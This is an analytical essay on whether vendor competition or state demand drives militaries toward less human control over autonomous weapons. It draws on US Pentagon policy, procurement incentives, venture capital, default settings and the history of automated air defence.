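# Whether commercial competition pushes militaries toward less human control over lethal force

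## What is the claim, and what would count as less human control?

Autonomous weapons are those that can pick out and attack targets without a person choosing each one. They are older than the current boom in artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in the online law and security journal Just Security. Software can now recognise many more kinds of target, and venture-backed startups and AI laboratories compete with the established arms contractors, largely on speed, low cost and autonomy. Anduril, an American startup, advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator".

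Governments are eager to buy autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build them and supply them across the US military, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. It is hard to tell from outside whether governments or the companies selling to them are driving this demand. The difference matters for keeping people in charge of lethal force, because procurement rules might slow a race between companies for sales but would do little about a race between states.

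### Two explanations

The supplier-push explanation holds that competition among vendors, the companies that sell weapons or military software, pushes militaries toward less human control. On this account, vendors try to outdo each other by offering more autonomy, and officers base their requirements, the written statements of what a system must do for the military to buy it, on what vendors have shown them. Doctrine, a military's official guidance on how its forces fight, then adapts to the equipment. The explanation implies that without this competition, the same armed forces facing the same enemies would keep a person closer to each decision to kill.

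The state-demand explanation, by contrast, holds that governments and armed forces set the direction, based on perceived threats and battlefield experience, and vendors respond. American officials worry about China. They also watch Ukraine, where drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties by the estimate in the Reuters report, and they want weapons that still work when an enemy jams the radio link. On this view, the armed forces would order much the same weapons without the startups, from whoever could build them, including state arsenals.

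Both can be partly true. In one speech, Hegseth cited the pace of war, a claim about threats, and "advanced commercial manufacturing", a claim about supply. The threat may also determine the problem while the market influences the solution. For example, jamming creates a need for drones that keep working when jammed. A military can meet that need with a tougher radio link or with software that needs no link, and sellers may influence which option it hears most about.

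### What US policy asks of the human

The U.S. definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09 ("the autonomy directive"). The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, first issued the directive in 2012, and in June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days. Under the 2023 text, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can pick its targets and attack them with no more input from a person. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

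A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if a person chooses what it will hit. It may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The operator may choose a specific target group, meaning a discrete set of things such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the Pentagon expressly excludes a general class or type of target, such as all tanks of a particular model.

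Most public discussion instead describes human control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised weapons, and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. These matches are useful but inexact. With semi-autonomous weapons, an operator can select a group of targets, such as a tank formation, and several weapons may then strike it without anyone approving each hit. The directive's glossary also counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so a company that advertises a human on the loop is advertising an autonomous weapon by the American definition.

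Under US policy, the design of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let the people who command and operate them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service explains that people must therefore take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control the weapon by hand. The standard does not require someone to approve every strike, though people often assume it does, and US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. A commander who sends a well-tested weapon into a defined area for a defined hour could satisfy the standard without ever seeing a target. In 2018, the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term, saying that the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

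Some parts of the autonomy directive are more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three must approve it before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are some operator-supervised weapons, mainly those that defend bases, crewed platforms and deployed drones against incoming attack and target only equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A maker therefore benefits from having its product labeled "semi-autonomous", because the label exempts it from both rounds of approval. Just Security warns that contractors will tend to describe their products in whichever terms win the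 contract.

US officials prefer the term "judgment" to "control", which almost everyone else uses. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that they find "control" misleading and too restrictive, because it suggests a tool that depends on constant human input. It quotes the US delegation to the United Nations talks on these weapons, which argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a machine's recommendations has full control but exercises almost no judgment. That is a good argument, and it shows why counting the humans in the loop is not enough. But a standard based on judgment also lets a government call nearly any arrangement adequate, because outsiders cannot inspect how much judgment went into the planning.

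Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control" instead. That phrase has no agreed definition either, but the people who use it generally want binding international limits on what a weapon may do in an attack, whereas the Pentagon's standard is an internal rule that the Pentagon can rewrite. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, treats predictability, reliability and realistic testing as conditions for meaningful control, and the Pentagon would agree with that. The paper also proposes a ban on any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be a civilian bus by the afternoon. The Pentagon's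 autonomy directive allows an autonomous weapon aimed at people if it passes senior review, while the ICRC's proposal would ban it regardless of review.

Diplomats have tried to combine the two vocabularies. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the combined phrase hides the old disagreement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that during the 2025 sessions the group's chair asked delegates whether the phrase allows people to exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), welcomed the draft's emphasis on the role of humans in the use of force. The group's chair later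 told a United Nations preparatory committee that the experts had adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In November, however, states agreed only to work on a possible accord for two more years, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### Policy, doctrine, requirements and practice

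"The military is giving up human control" can refer to a change in at least four things, any of which can change without the others. Policy is what a government permits, as in the autonomy directive. Doctrine includes documents such as the US joint publication on targeting. Requirements set what the next drone must be able to do that the last one could not. Practice is what crews actually do in the field.

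Crews may use a weapon with more or less human control than its maker advertises. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. Just Security concludes that the drones are potentially autonomous but reportedly operated as semi-autonomous weapons. The Turkish Kargu-2 may be the opposite case. Its maker, STM, says a human operator carries out its precision strikes, but a 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which STM disputes.

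The supplier-push explanation is a claim about requirements and doctrine, so neither boasts in a sales brochure nor improvisation by a Ukrainian crew at the front supports it. Practice is the hardest of the four to observe from outside. Firlej and Taeihagh studied how the US government turns its general policy into detailed rules. They used only public documents and cautioned that some military rules, such as the rules of engagement, are classified.

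Capability limits all the rest. A military can buy a drone with an autonomous mode and order its crews to leave the mode off. Human control is then the same in practice, but it now depends on an order that a commander can change in an afternoon. The autonomy directive accounts for this by requiring the senior review for a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, even if its crews only ever use the semi-autonomous one.

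### Measuring control

Arguments over the word "autonomous" rarely settle anything, so it helps to ask about things an observer could in principle count or check:

- Who initiates the engagement? Either a person picks this target, or software matches sensor data to a description that somebody loaded earlier.
- How many seconds does a person have for each decision?
- How many weapons does one operator handle at once?
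- Can anyone abort the strike, and until what moment?
- How wide an area, and how long a time, does one authorisation cover?

Several of these measures already appear in official texts. The GGE on LAWS listed limits on types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements among the ways to keep a weapon's effects under control, along with timely deactivation. The Pentagon's rule on timeframe and geographic area is similar. Seconds per decision and weapons per operator address the American point about an operator who presses the button reflexively, because both affect whether a person has any chance to think.

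They are also linked by arithmetic. If each drone presents its operator with a possible target every *T* seconds on average, an operator with *n* drones has an average of at most *T*/*n* seconds for each decision. If *T* is two minutes, an operator has at most 120 seconds per decision with one drone and six seconds with twenty. Real targets come in clusters, so the operator will sometimes have even less time. A force can therefore reduce human control without changing its policy by giving each operator more drones, until the person who approves every strike has too little time to do more than react.

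These measures do not show whether a strike is lawful or wise. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper that automating target identification and engagement could make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less risky for civilians. That may be true, but a military could make fewer mistakes and still have less human control over its strikes, and the claim here is about control.

### One drone, three configurations

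The examples all use the same small attack drone, which has a camera, a warhead and a radio link. Only its software and orders differ.

In the remotely piloted version, an operator watches the video, chooses a vehicle and steers the drone into it. With terminal guidance, the operator still chooses the vehicle, but software flies the last stretch, often after the radio link is gone. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a flying munition from the American firm AeroVironment, worked roughly like this, with operators piloting until the final dive. In the area-search version, someone enters a boundary, a time limit and a target class, such as "tanks", and the drone attacks what its software classifies as a tank, without a person choosing the specific vehicle. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack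 targets without an operator.

| | Remotely piloted | Terminal guidance onto a chosen target | Area search for a target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who initiates the engagement | Operator | Operator | Software, within preset limits |
| Time for the decision | As long as the target stays in view | The same until lock-on, then none | None per target, unless a supervisor is watching |
| Weapons per operator | One | One at a time, but the operator is free after lock-on | Potentially many |
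| Chance to abort | Until impact, if the link holds | Until the link drops | Only with a working link or a built-in cut-off |
| What one authorisation covers | One target | One target or specific group | Anything in the class, within the area and time |
| Status under the autonomy directive | Arguably outside it, as a manually guided munition | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |

Moving from piloting to terminal guidance removes a little human control, mainly the last chance to call off the attack if a child walks into view. Moving to area search removes much more. A classifier chooses the target instead of a person, and the authorisation covers not just one vehicle but every vehicle of that kind that enters the boundary, including some that nobody knew about when the drone took off. Yet a vendor might present both steps as the same kind of software upgrade, and "AI-enabled targeting" could describe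 either.

When a weapon searches an area for targets, how much control people lose depends on the limits set on the search. Searching a one-kilometre square of open ground for ten minutes, with a supervisor watching, is close to an ordinary attack on a known position. People have much less control over a weapon that searches fifty kilometres of road for six hours with no communications link. The Pentagon would class both weapons as autonomous, which is a reason to consider area, duration and supervision alongside the label.

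Some cases are hard to classify under the directive. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether drones that then hunt for individual tanks are still engaging the group the operator selected. It also classifies munitions that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets. In such cases the category depends more on timing and tactics than on the weapon's technology, and a vendor with an area-search product has an obvious interest in a broad reading of "semi-autonomous".

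### Telling the two explanations apart

If supplier push is at work, vendors should offer capabilities before militaries ask for them. For example, a company would show a drone that searches by itself, and a military would later write a requirement for that ability. Human control should also decrease as vendor competition increases, when threat is held equal. Of two militaries that face the same enemy, the one with more companies competing to supply it should let each authorisation cover a larger area and give each operator more weapons.

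If state demand, rather than commercial competition, pushes militaries toward less human control, we would expect official plans to come before vendor offers. We would also expect state-run arms industries, where companies don't compete for contracts in the same way, to move in the same direction, and governments to override vendors who ask for restraint. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which broke out in February 2026 partly over the use of the company's AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, is the obvious case to check for that last prediction.

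These tests are useful, but none is conclusive. Dates are the easiest evidence to collect and also to misread. A vendor may build a product early because it has correctly guessed what the generals will want, and an official plan may follow private briefings that left no public trace. Comparing countries is difficult because no two face quite the same threat, and the most frightened governments may also attract the most vendors. If control also declined where the arms industry is state-run, that would show that commercial competition is not necessary for the decline, but not that competition adds nothing elsewhere. A state arsenal may also be copying what a foreign startup displayed first.

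Competition can also matter when a government overrules a cautious supplier. The government has made its own preference clear, but its threat to go elsewhere is credible only if another company is ready to take the contract. If one is, competition lets the government enforce its decision.

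## How could competition between suppliers reduce human control?

Competition could reduce human control over weapons by giving a cautious supplier a rival ready to replace it, but also in other ways. Vendors may win contracts by promising faster attacks with smaller crews, and their investors may want growth so fast that it leaves little time for testing. Officers may write a requirement around a prototype that a company has already shown them. Crews may get used to the software's default settings. Any of these could happen without the others. Most people who write about them focus more on procurement and military culture than on who approves an attack, so their arguments are usually weakest at the last step, which links what a company sells to what an operator decides.

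### Selling speed and smaller crews

Having a person approve each strike takes time and adds to a military's wage bill. A vendor whose software takes over some of that work can offer faster attacks or smaller crews, and its competitors then have to match the offer or explain why their product is slower and costs more to run. Officers who have seen one operator handle a dozen drones may make that ratio a requirement in the next procurement.

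An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the incentive. Twelve drones reach separate targets within the same 120 seconds, and an operator needs 60 seconds to examine a target and approve the strike. One operator can therefore approve only two strikes in time, so the buyer must pay for six operators if it wants a person to approve all twelve. Otherwise it must slow the attack down or delegate decisions to software.

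| What the buyer does | Operators | Time for all twelve decisions | Human decision on each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for a full crew | 6 | 120 seconds | Yes, with 60 seconds each |
| Slows the attack | 1 | 12 minutes | Yes, with 60 seconds each |
| Delegates the decision | 1, supervising | 120 seconds | No |
| Hurries the operator | 1 | 120 seconds | In form only, with 10 seconds each |

Slowing the attack gives the enemy ten more minutes to move away or shoot the drones down. Hurrying the operator has no such drawback, and the military can still say that a person approves every strike. But a vendor that lets operators delegate strike decisions can truthfully advertise six times as many strikes per operator in those two minutes.

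The saving is smaller than the table suggests if the operators can do other work. This attack lasts two minutes, so the same six people could approve strikes for several other units during the day. If the twelve targets are one tank formation, an operator might also select the whole formation at once, which would count as semi-autonomous under the autonomy directive.

Even a military with only one supplier would want to use fewer operators, which weakens the case that competition between suppliers reduces human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes military competition between states, rather than suppliers, as a source of pressure to cut corners on safety testing and oversight. Commercial competition adds to that pressure only if suppliers offer systems with less human control than the armed forces would have asked for, or offer them sooner.

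### Investors who need fast growth

Venture capital firms use money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy people to buy shares in young companies, and try to sell those shares at a large profit within about ten years. The political theorist Elke Schwarz (2025) argues in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* that these firms now influence both how the US military buys weapons and how it thinks about fighting.

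Her argument starts with how venture funds make money. Most companies in a fund fail or do only moderately well, and about 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns, so the winners have to grow enormously, sometimes to 50 or 100 times the original investment. Selling a defence startup to an established contractor rarely pays that well, normally fetching a multiple of one or two, compared with ten or fifteen in much of the software business. The startup therefore has to get big enough to list on the stock market and look more valuable at each funding round on the way. Those rounds come every 12 to 18 months, but most of the Pentagon used to take 18 to 24 months just to finalise a contract.

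Since investors can't wait that long, Schwarz argues, they try to change the customer by lobbying, backing companies that sue, and claiming that existing weapons are obsolete, bureaucracy is the main obstacle and a war with China may be close. These claims create a sense that the military lacks something, which the startup then supplies. She sees the results in the Pentagon's own language. A 2022 guidebook on prototyping recommends failing fast and cheaply, as a startup would, and an Army experiment called the 10X Platoon aimed for better decisions made ten times faster.

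A tenfold increase in speed could mean cutting an operator's 60 seconds to six, which would matter a great deal for human control, or getting information to the operator sooner, which would leave the 60 seconds unchanged. In any case, shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence. Schwarz also cites Replicator, the Pentagon's 2023 programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, because its timetable and products suit venture-backed companies. But the official who announced it gave China's larger forces as the reason, and the state-demand explanation accounts for the programme just as well.

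Schwarz (2026), in *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, says little about who approves a strike, but her argument about investors' demand for growth extends to that question fairly naturally. A company can sell weapons that need one trained operator each only as fast as the military trains operators. Without that limit it can sell thousands, which is the growth its investors want. Schwarz adds that startups have to overpromise to keep investors' money coming between funding rounds. A commander who believes an inflated claim about target recognition may give the software more freedom than its performance justifies.

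The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, published *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* in 2024. The brief warns that private money could rush AI-controlled weapons into service before anyone has fully assessed the risks or tested the weapons properly. It calls for public debate before any move to warfare with much less human intervention in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. It does not describe a case in which investor pressure removed an approval step.

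One of their examples shows how the mechanism can fail. Rebellion Defense, a military software startup, was valued at $1 billion two years after its founding and had $150 million in venture capital. Its investors needed growth and acted as Schwarz says investors do. The company hired lobbyists and former Pentagon employees, gave officials tours, and bet its future on an AI tool for spotting battlefield threats. The Pentagon still declined to fund the tool, and the chief executive resigned in 2023.

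Most startups are also still small suppliers. FitzGerald's *A Tale of Two Markets* (2026) reports that the 100 leading startups in an annual ranking by the Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry body, won $4.3 billion in awards in 2025, while the Pentagon commits more than $450 billion a year to contracts. The startups' share was less than 1%, although their awards grew 22% over the previous year, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026). Investors put about $49 billion into defence technology in 2025, but most of the contracts they are counting on have not arrived. That could make companies more desperate to please the buyer, or drive investors away. FitzGerald thinks that startups without production contracts will struggle and that many will have to merge.

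Schwarz concedes that the armed forces might benefit from moving faster in some areas, and that some autonomy may give an advantage in combat. She doubts whether hurried purchases from startups are the way to get that advantage.

### The investors' own case

*The Commercial-First Future of Robotics & Autonomy in Defense* (Hsu and Kislovskiy, 2025) urges the Pentagon to buy autonomous technology mainly from commercial companies. Its publisher, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has a large financial stake in such purchases. The firm has invested in Anduril and in the drone company Shield AI, and it backs 15 of the 100 startups in a 2026 ranking, according to Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026).

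Hsu and Kislovskiy base their case on a change in how engineers build autonomous machines. Companies used to design the hardware and software of each machine together. Now sensors and computers are closer to standard goods, and the software comes in separate, reusable parts for recognising the surroundings, working out the machine's position, planning its route and controlling its movements. A company can develop these parts for cars, mines or farms and adapt them for the military. The Pentagon gets them sooner and pays less, because companies do much of the research "on their own dime". Hsu and Kislovskiy say speed is "primarily" what justifies many startups' existence, and they point to Ukraine, which turned to commercial suppliers and got new equipment to the front quickly.

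This is a good argument about navigation. When a drone can navigate without satellite signals, its operator doesn't have to steer and can spend that time looking at the target. Civilian customers may also have found many of the product's faults before soldiers use it. But the civilian market helps least with choosing targets, the part of autonomy that matters most for human control. Mining companies don't need software that decides whom to attack, and a drone maker learns little from delivery flights about telling a soldier from a farmer.

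Hsu and Kislovskiy do not discuss who should approve an attack. They treat greater autonomy as a matter of consensus and ask how to obtain it. Schwarz would presumably see this as an example of the talk of inevitability she criticises, but it doesn't show that the investors want people out of targeting decisions. Two of their points also favour the state-demand explanation, because in both the government states a goal and private researchers pursue it. They want companies to do research in response to "clear market signals" from the defence sector, and they credit the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which ran a prize competition for driverless vehicles, with setting the direction for much of the field.

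### Prototypes that come before requirements

Militaries are supposed to state what they need before companies compete to build it, but a startup with private money can build its product first, demonstrate it to officers, and win a small contract for a prototype. The officers may then write a requirement based on what the product can do. If the prototype picks out vehicles by itself, the requirement may include that ability, and a competitor whose drone relies on an operator to pick them out would no longer qualify.

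Saildrone built uncrewed boats well before there was demand for them. Its founder says in CBN News' *Silicon Valley's Defense Tech Boom Fuels Pentagon Push to Field New Weapons* that when he tried to sell to the US Navy in 2013, "they literally laughed at me". In 2015 the company began working with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Its boats now track ships and smugglers, and a newer model has launched missiles in a Navy exercise.

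A vendor can offer a capability years before a military wants it, as the supplier-push explanation predicts. But the Navy kept the approval step when it took up the company's offer, and human operators still made the lethal decisions in that exercise. The founder says that customers are now the ones asking for more sophisticated equipment, including weapons.

The Pentagon increasingly uses "other transaction" agreements, which avoid the usual procurement regulations and suit companies that have never dealt with the government. Schwarz objects that these agreements also come with less oversight. She borrows the term "prototype warfare" from the political scientist Marijn Hoijtink to describe experimenting that accepts risk and failure in return for speed. If the military experiments with target selection in a real war, failures may kill civilians.

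Most prototypes don't reach production, however. FitzGerald cites government auditors who reviewed 450 of the Defense Innovation Unit's prototype awards from 2016 to 2023 and found that only 14% led to production. Among completed prototypes, the figure was 51%. The Pentagon doesn't track how many prototypes lead to ordinary contracts instead, so the true rate could be higher. A demonstration alone doesn't commit the buyer to a purchase, and it may discourage one.

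Private money may still determine which prototypes officers get to see. JNS's *Military innovation largely driven by startups, Pentagon official tells Tel Aviv audience* reports that Matthew Shortal, a senior official at the Defense Innovation Unit, said startups, rather than traditional contractors, drive US military innovation. He compared $11 billion of research spending by the five largest contractors in 2025 with $49 billion from venture capital. This comparison overstates startups' research spending, because venture investment also pays for factories, salespeople and lawyers. Vendors sometimes also help describe the problems the military needs to solve. Berliner Zeitung's *Elon Musk soll die Kriegsführung der Zukunft im Pentagon mitgestalten* reports that Hegseth has asked Elon Musk and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, to join other experts in studying how warfare will change. Musk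 and Luckey may well influence the study's conclusions, but the government chose to involve them.

### Undercutting a vendor that keeps a restriction

A vendor might refuse to sell a weapon, or software for weapons, unless a person approves each strike. If the buyer finds the condition inconvenient and a competitor offers much the same product without it, the vendor loses the sale. Other vendors then drop similar conditions to avoid losing sales themselves, though they might all have preferred to keep them if their competitors had kept them too.

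The best-known early case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to use AI to find targets and other intelligence. Google was its main industry partner until 2018, when thousands of employees protested and the company withdrew. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Palantir, a data analytics company, quickly took over the contract. The Quincy Institute instead says that Anduril took a leading role, and adds that Google assured the Pentagon it would still supply its general cloud platform.

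On either account, the work continued. The case supports the first half of the mechanism, in which a willing company replaces a reluctant one. It provides less evidence about the second half, because Google's employees objected to military work as such, and Google wasn't offering a version of Maven with stronger human control. It also doesn't show that the companies that stepped in had given up restrictions to compete. The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic is a closer test, because Anthropic did insist on limits for fully autonomous weapons.

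Undercutting a competitor works only if the substitute is good enough and the buyer can switch easily. Toh and Mullins report that the military has struggled to remove Anthropic's Claude from important systems. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) introduces the term "supplier boundary control" for the risk that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal will limit what a military can decide to do. But a military's dependence on a vendor with no close competitor could also let that vendor insist on a human approval step.

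A supplier can gain an advantage over its rivals by dropping a restriction only if the buyer dislikes that restriction. If the military wants a person to approve each strike, a supplier that removes this step makes its product worse. A rule requiring all suppliers to include the step would also stop any of them from winning a contract by leaving it out.

### Defaults that become normal practice

People tend to keep the default settings in software. One version of a targeting program might strike only if the operator presses "approve", while another strikes after fifteen seconds unless the operator presses "stop". A military might buy the second version because it is faster in demonstrations. Crews would then train on it, instructors would write manuals around it, and officers would plan operations that depend on its speed. After some years, it could be normal for operators to supervise strikes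 with the power to stop them (a human "on the loop") rather than approve each one (a human "in the loop"), even though nobody decided to make that change.

Kamien (2026) argues in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield* that categories can have a similar effect. The command platforms he describes combine satellite images, intercepted signals and other data, and sort them into categories such as "threat". Contractors own many of the definitions behind those categories and can change them without notice. Once a platform flags something as a threat, the label appears in briefings and affects which options commanders consider, so the contractor's choices become "de facto doctrine".

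In one example, an experienced analyst sees an adversary's forces moving in what looks like preparation for an attack. The platform shows green because the vendor set its threshold for a different adversary in a different region. The analyst would call it amber, but the definitions are proprietary, so she can't show her commander where the software went wrong. The software could also show red for a harmless convoy. A person would still approve the strike, but the software would already have determined what that person saw. AI coding tools may make this worse, since they can rename categories or merge thresholds while tidying up a program.

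Kamien runs a company that sells intelligence and wargaming services to national security clients, and he acknowledges his interest in who wins contracts. He argues from his experience and from reasoning about how such platforms work, and doesn't document a case in which a vendor's definition changed who could authorise an attack.

Lock-in makes the defaults hard to reverse. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, and licenses it to the US military, although taxpayers funded its development. Toh and Mullins argue that a military that rents its software can do little to oversee the models and data behind its decisions. Contracts can also be long. Anduril has a ten-year deal worth more than $20 billion, according to The Washington Times (2026). A military that regrets a setting in the second year may have to retrain thousands of people to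 change supplier.

A competitor can undercut a cautious vendor only if the buyer can switch suppliers easily, whereas defaults become hard to change because the buyer can't switch easily. Both mechanisms can still affect the same product at different times. Companies may compete hard before the contract is awarded, when dropping an approval step helps them win, and face little competition afterwards, when the military might want the step restored.

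Lock-in would preserve strong human control just as well if the winning product had an approval step that crews came to rely on. The buyer can also refuse to accept the vendor's choices. Kamien recommends that the government own the definitions, record all changes to them and make vendors build on them. Congress has already ordered the Pentagon to set common standards for such definitions, though he says the most important command platforms are not yet included. A weapons contract could state the default setting and forbid the vendor to change it in an update.

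### Competition amplifies what the buyer scores

A bidding contest, again with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the buyer. Two companies offer a drone, and the buyer scores each bid out of ten for speed and for assurance, meaning evidence that the weapon will do what its commander intends and nothing else. Bid A keeps the approval step and scores 6 for speed and 9 for assurance. Bid B drops the step and scores 9 for speed and 5 for assurance. If *s* is the weight on speed and *a* the weight on assurance, bid A wins when

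6*s* + 9*a* > 9*s* + 5*a*, or *a* > ¾*s*.

Company A wins only if the buyer gives assurance more than three quarters of the weight it gives speed. With equal weights, A wins 15 points to 14. If speed counts double, B wins 23 to 21, even though neither company has changed its drone.

If A were the only bidder, the buyer would get an approval step however it weighted its criteria. With two bidders, the weights determine whether it gets one. The loser will then redesign its product to score better in the next contest, and new companies will design for the same criteria from the start. Competition therefore strengthens the effect of the buyer's scoring. It reduces human control when buyers reward speed and give little credit for a person's judgment. In that case, the supplier-push and state-demand explanations are both partly right, because the state chooses what to reward and competition pushes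 suppliers further toward it.

*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) cites the procurement scholar Schooner's argument that no procurement system can achieve all of its usual goals, because several of them conflict.

The Pentagon has been fairly open about its current preference for speed. It issued three memoranda on AI and related matters on 9 January 2026, and Hegseth gave a speech three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said, as Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports. He ordered monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects deploy, and said that the Pentagon would treat obstacles in testing and evaluation as operational risks. In the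 AI strategy memo, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* concludes that the department now measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance.

That slightly overstates the case for weapons buying, because the memo covers AI across the whole department and doesn't set the scoring weights for any particular drone contract. Weapons also still fall under the autonomy directive. But a vendor who reads the memo will reasonably guess that the customer prefers a quick product to a slow and careful one. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the memo also describes commercial AI innovation as fuelling the race, so what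 companies can supply has already affected what the buyer thinks it should reward.

Competition could have the opposite effect if buyers could measure reliability and penalize suppliers whose products lacked it. Something like this happened in Ukraine, where forces switched to more dependable Chinese drones after many small drones from American startups proved expensive, faulty and hard to repair, according to the Quincy Institute. Soldiers quickly found out which drones worked, and they had alternatives. A peacetime buyer learns much less from a demonstration arranged by the vendor. The Quincy Institute recommends that Congress revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995, so that an independent body could check companies' claims.

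Competition could also make human control cheaper. In the staffing example, a company might design a better display that lets an operator judge a target properly in 20 seconds instead of 60. One operator could then approve six strikes in the two minutes, so the buyer would need two operators instead of six. A vendor has a reason to invest in such a display if buyers insist on the approval step, but removing the step is easier if buyers will accept delegation.

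A weapon can also become more reliable without giving people more control over it. Suppose bid B's supplier improves its drone's target recognition and raises its assurance score from 5 to 8, still without an approval step. Bid A now wins only if assurance counts for more than three times as much as speed. If bid B wins, the buyer has rewarded evidence that the weapon works, as critics of hurried procurement ask, and gets a more reliable drone that chooses its own targets. A buyer who wants a person to approve each strike has to make that a condition of bidding and specify how many seconds the person must have.

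## Were militaries already moving this way before the startups arrived?

By 1980 the US Navy had a gun that could find, track and fire on an incoming missile by itself. Anduril, probably the best-known new arms startup, was founded in 2017. If militaries were already handing decisions to machines before such startups began competing for contracts, the startups can't have caused the trend, though they may have sped it up.

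### Weapons that had to react faster than people

Anti-aircraft gunners in the Second World War still followed their targets by hand. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, argues that human control began to weaken when supersonic aircraft and better missiles left crews less time to react. The danger to ships became obvious in 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-supplied missiles that flew low over the water. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for last-ditch defence, was proposed the following year and entered service in 1980, according to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001). The council describes the original version as "completely autonomous".

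The Phalanx gun covers distances from 5 kilometres down to 300 metres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, crosses that stretch in about 16 seconds. But the gun is fairly ineffective near both ends of that range. If it is useful only between 2 kilometres and 500 metres, the crew has five seconds. Several missiles may arrive at once, so nobody could spend a minute examining each one. The Navy created such weapons for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times", according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains its ships.

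Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, was a response to the same worry. By the 1970s, existing defences no longer matched the threat in reaction time or firepower, according to an account of Aegis quoted in *Meaning-less Human Control*. The US Army's Missile Command conceived Patriot, a land-based missile system, in 1961, according to *Patriot*, a profile by the think tank CSIS. In a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS, John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes it as one of the first US tactical systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat. Soldiers can run it in semi-automatic or automatic mode. In automatic mode, air defences generally fire within preset limits while an operator watches and can abort.

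General Dynamics developed Phalanx, Raytheon developed Patriot and RCA developed Aegis. All three were large, established companies, and each system began with an armed service's need to stop an attack that its crews couldn't stop by hand. That supports the state-demand explanation, but only for one kind of weapon. These systems protect a ship or a base, mostly against machines, and the autonomy directive later exempted many of them from senior review. A military can accept automatic fire against missiles without agreeing to let software search for vehicles or people to attack.

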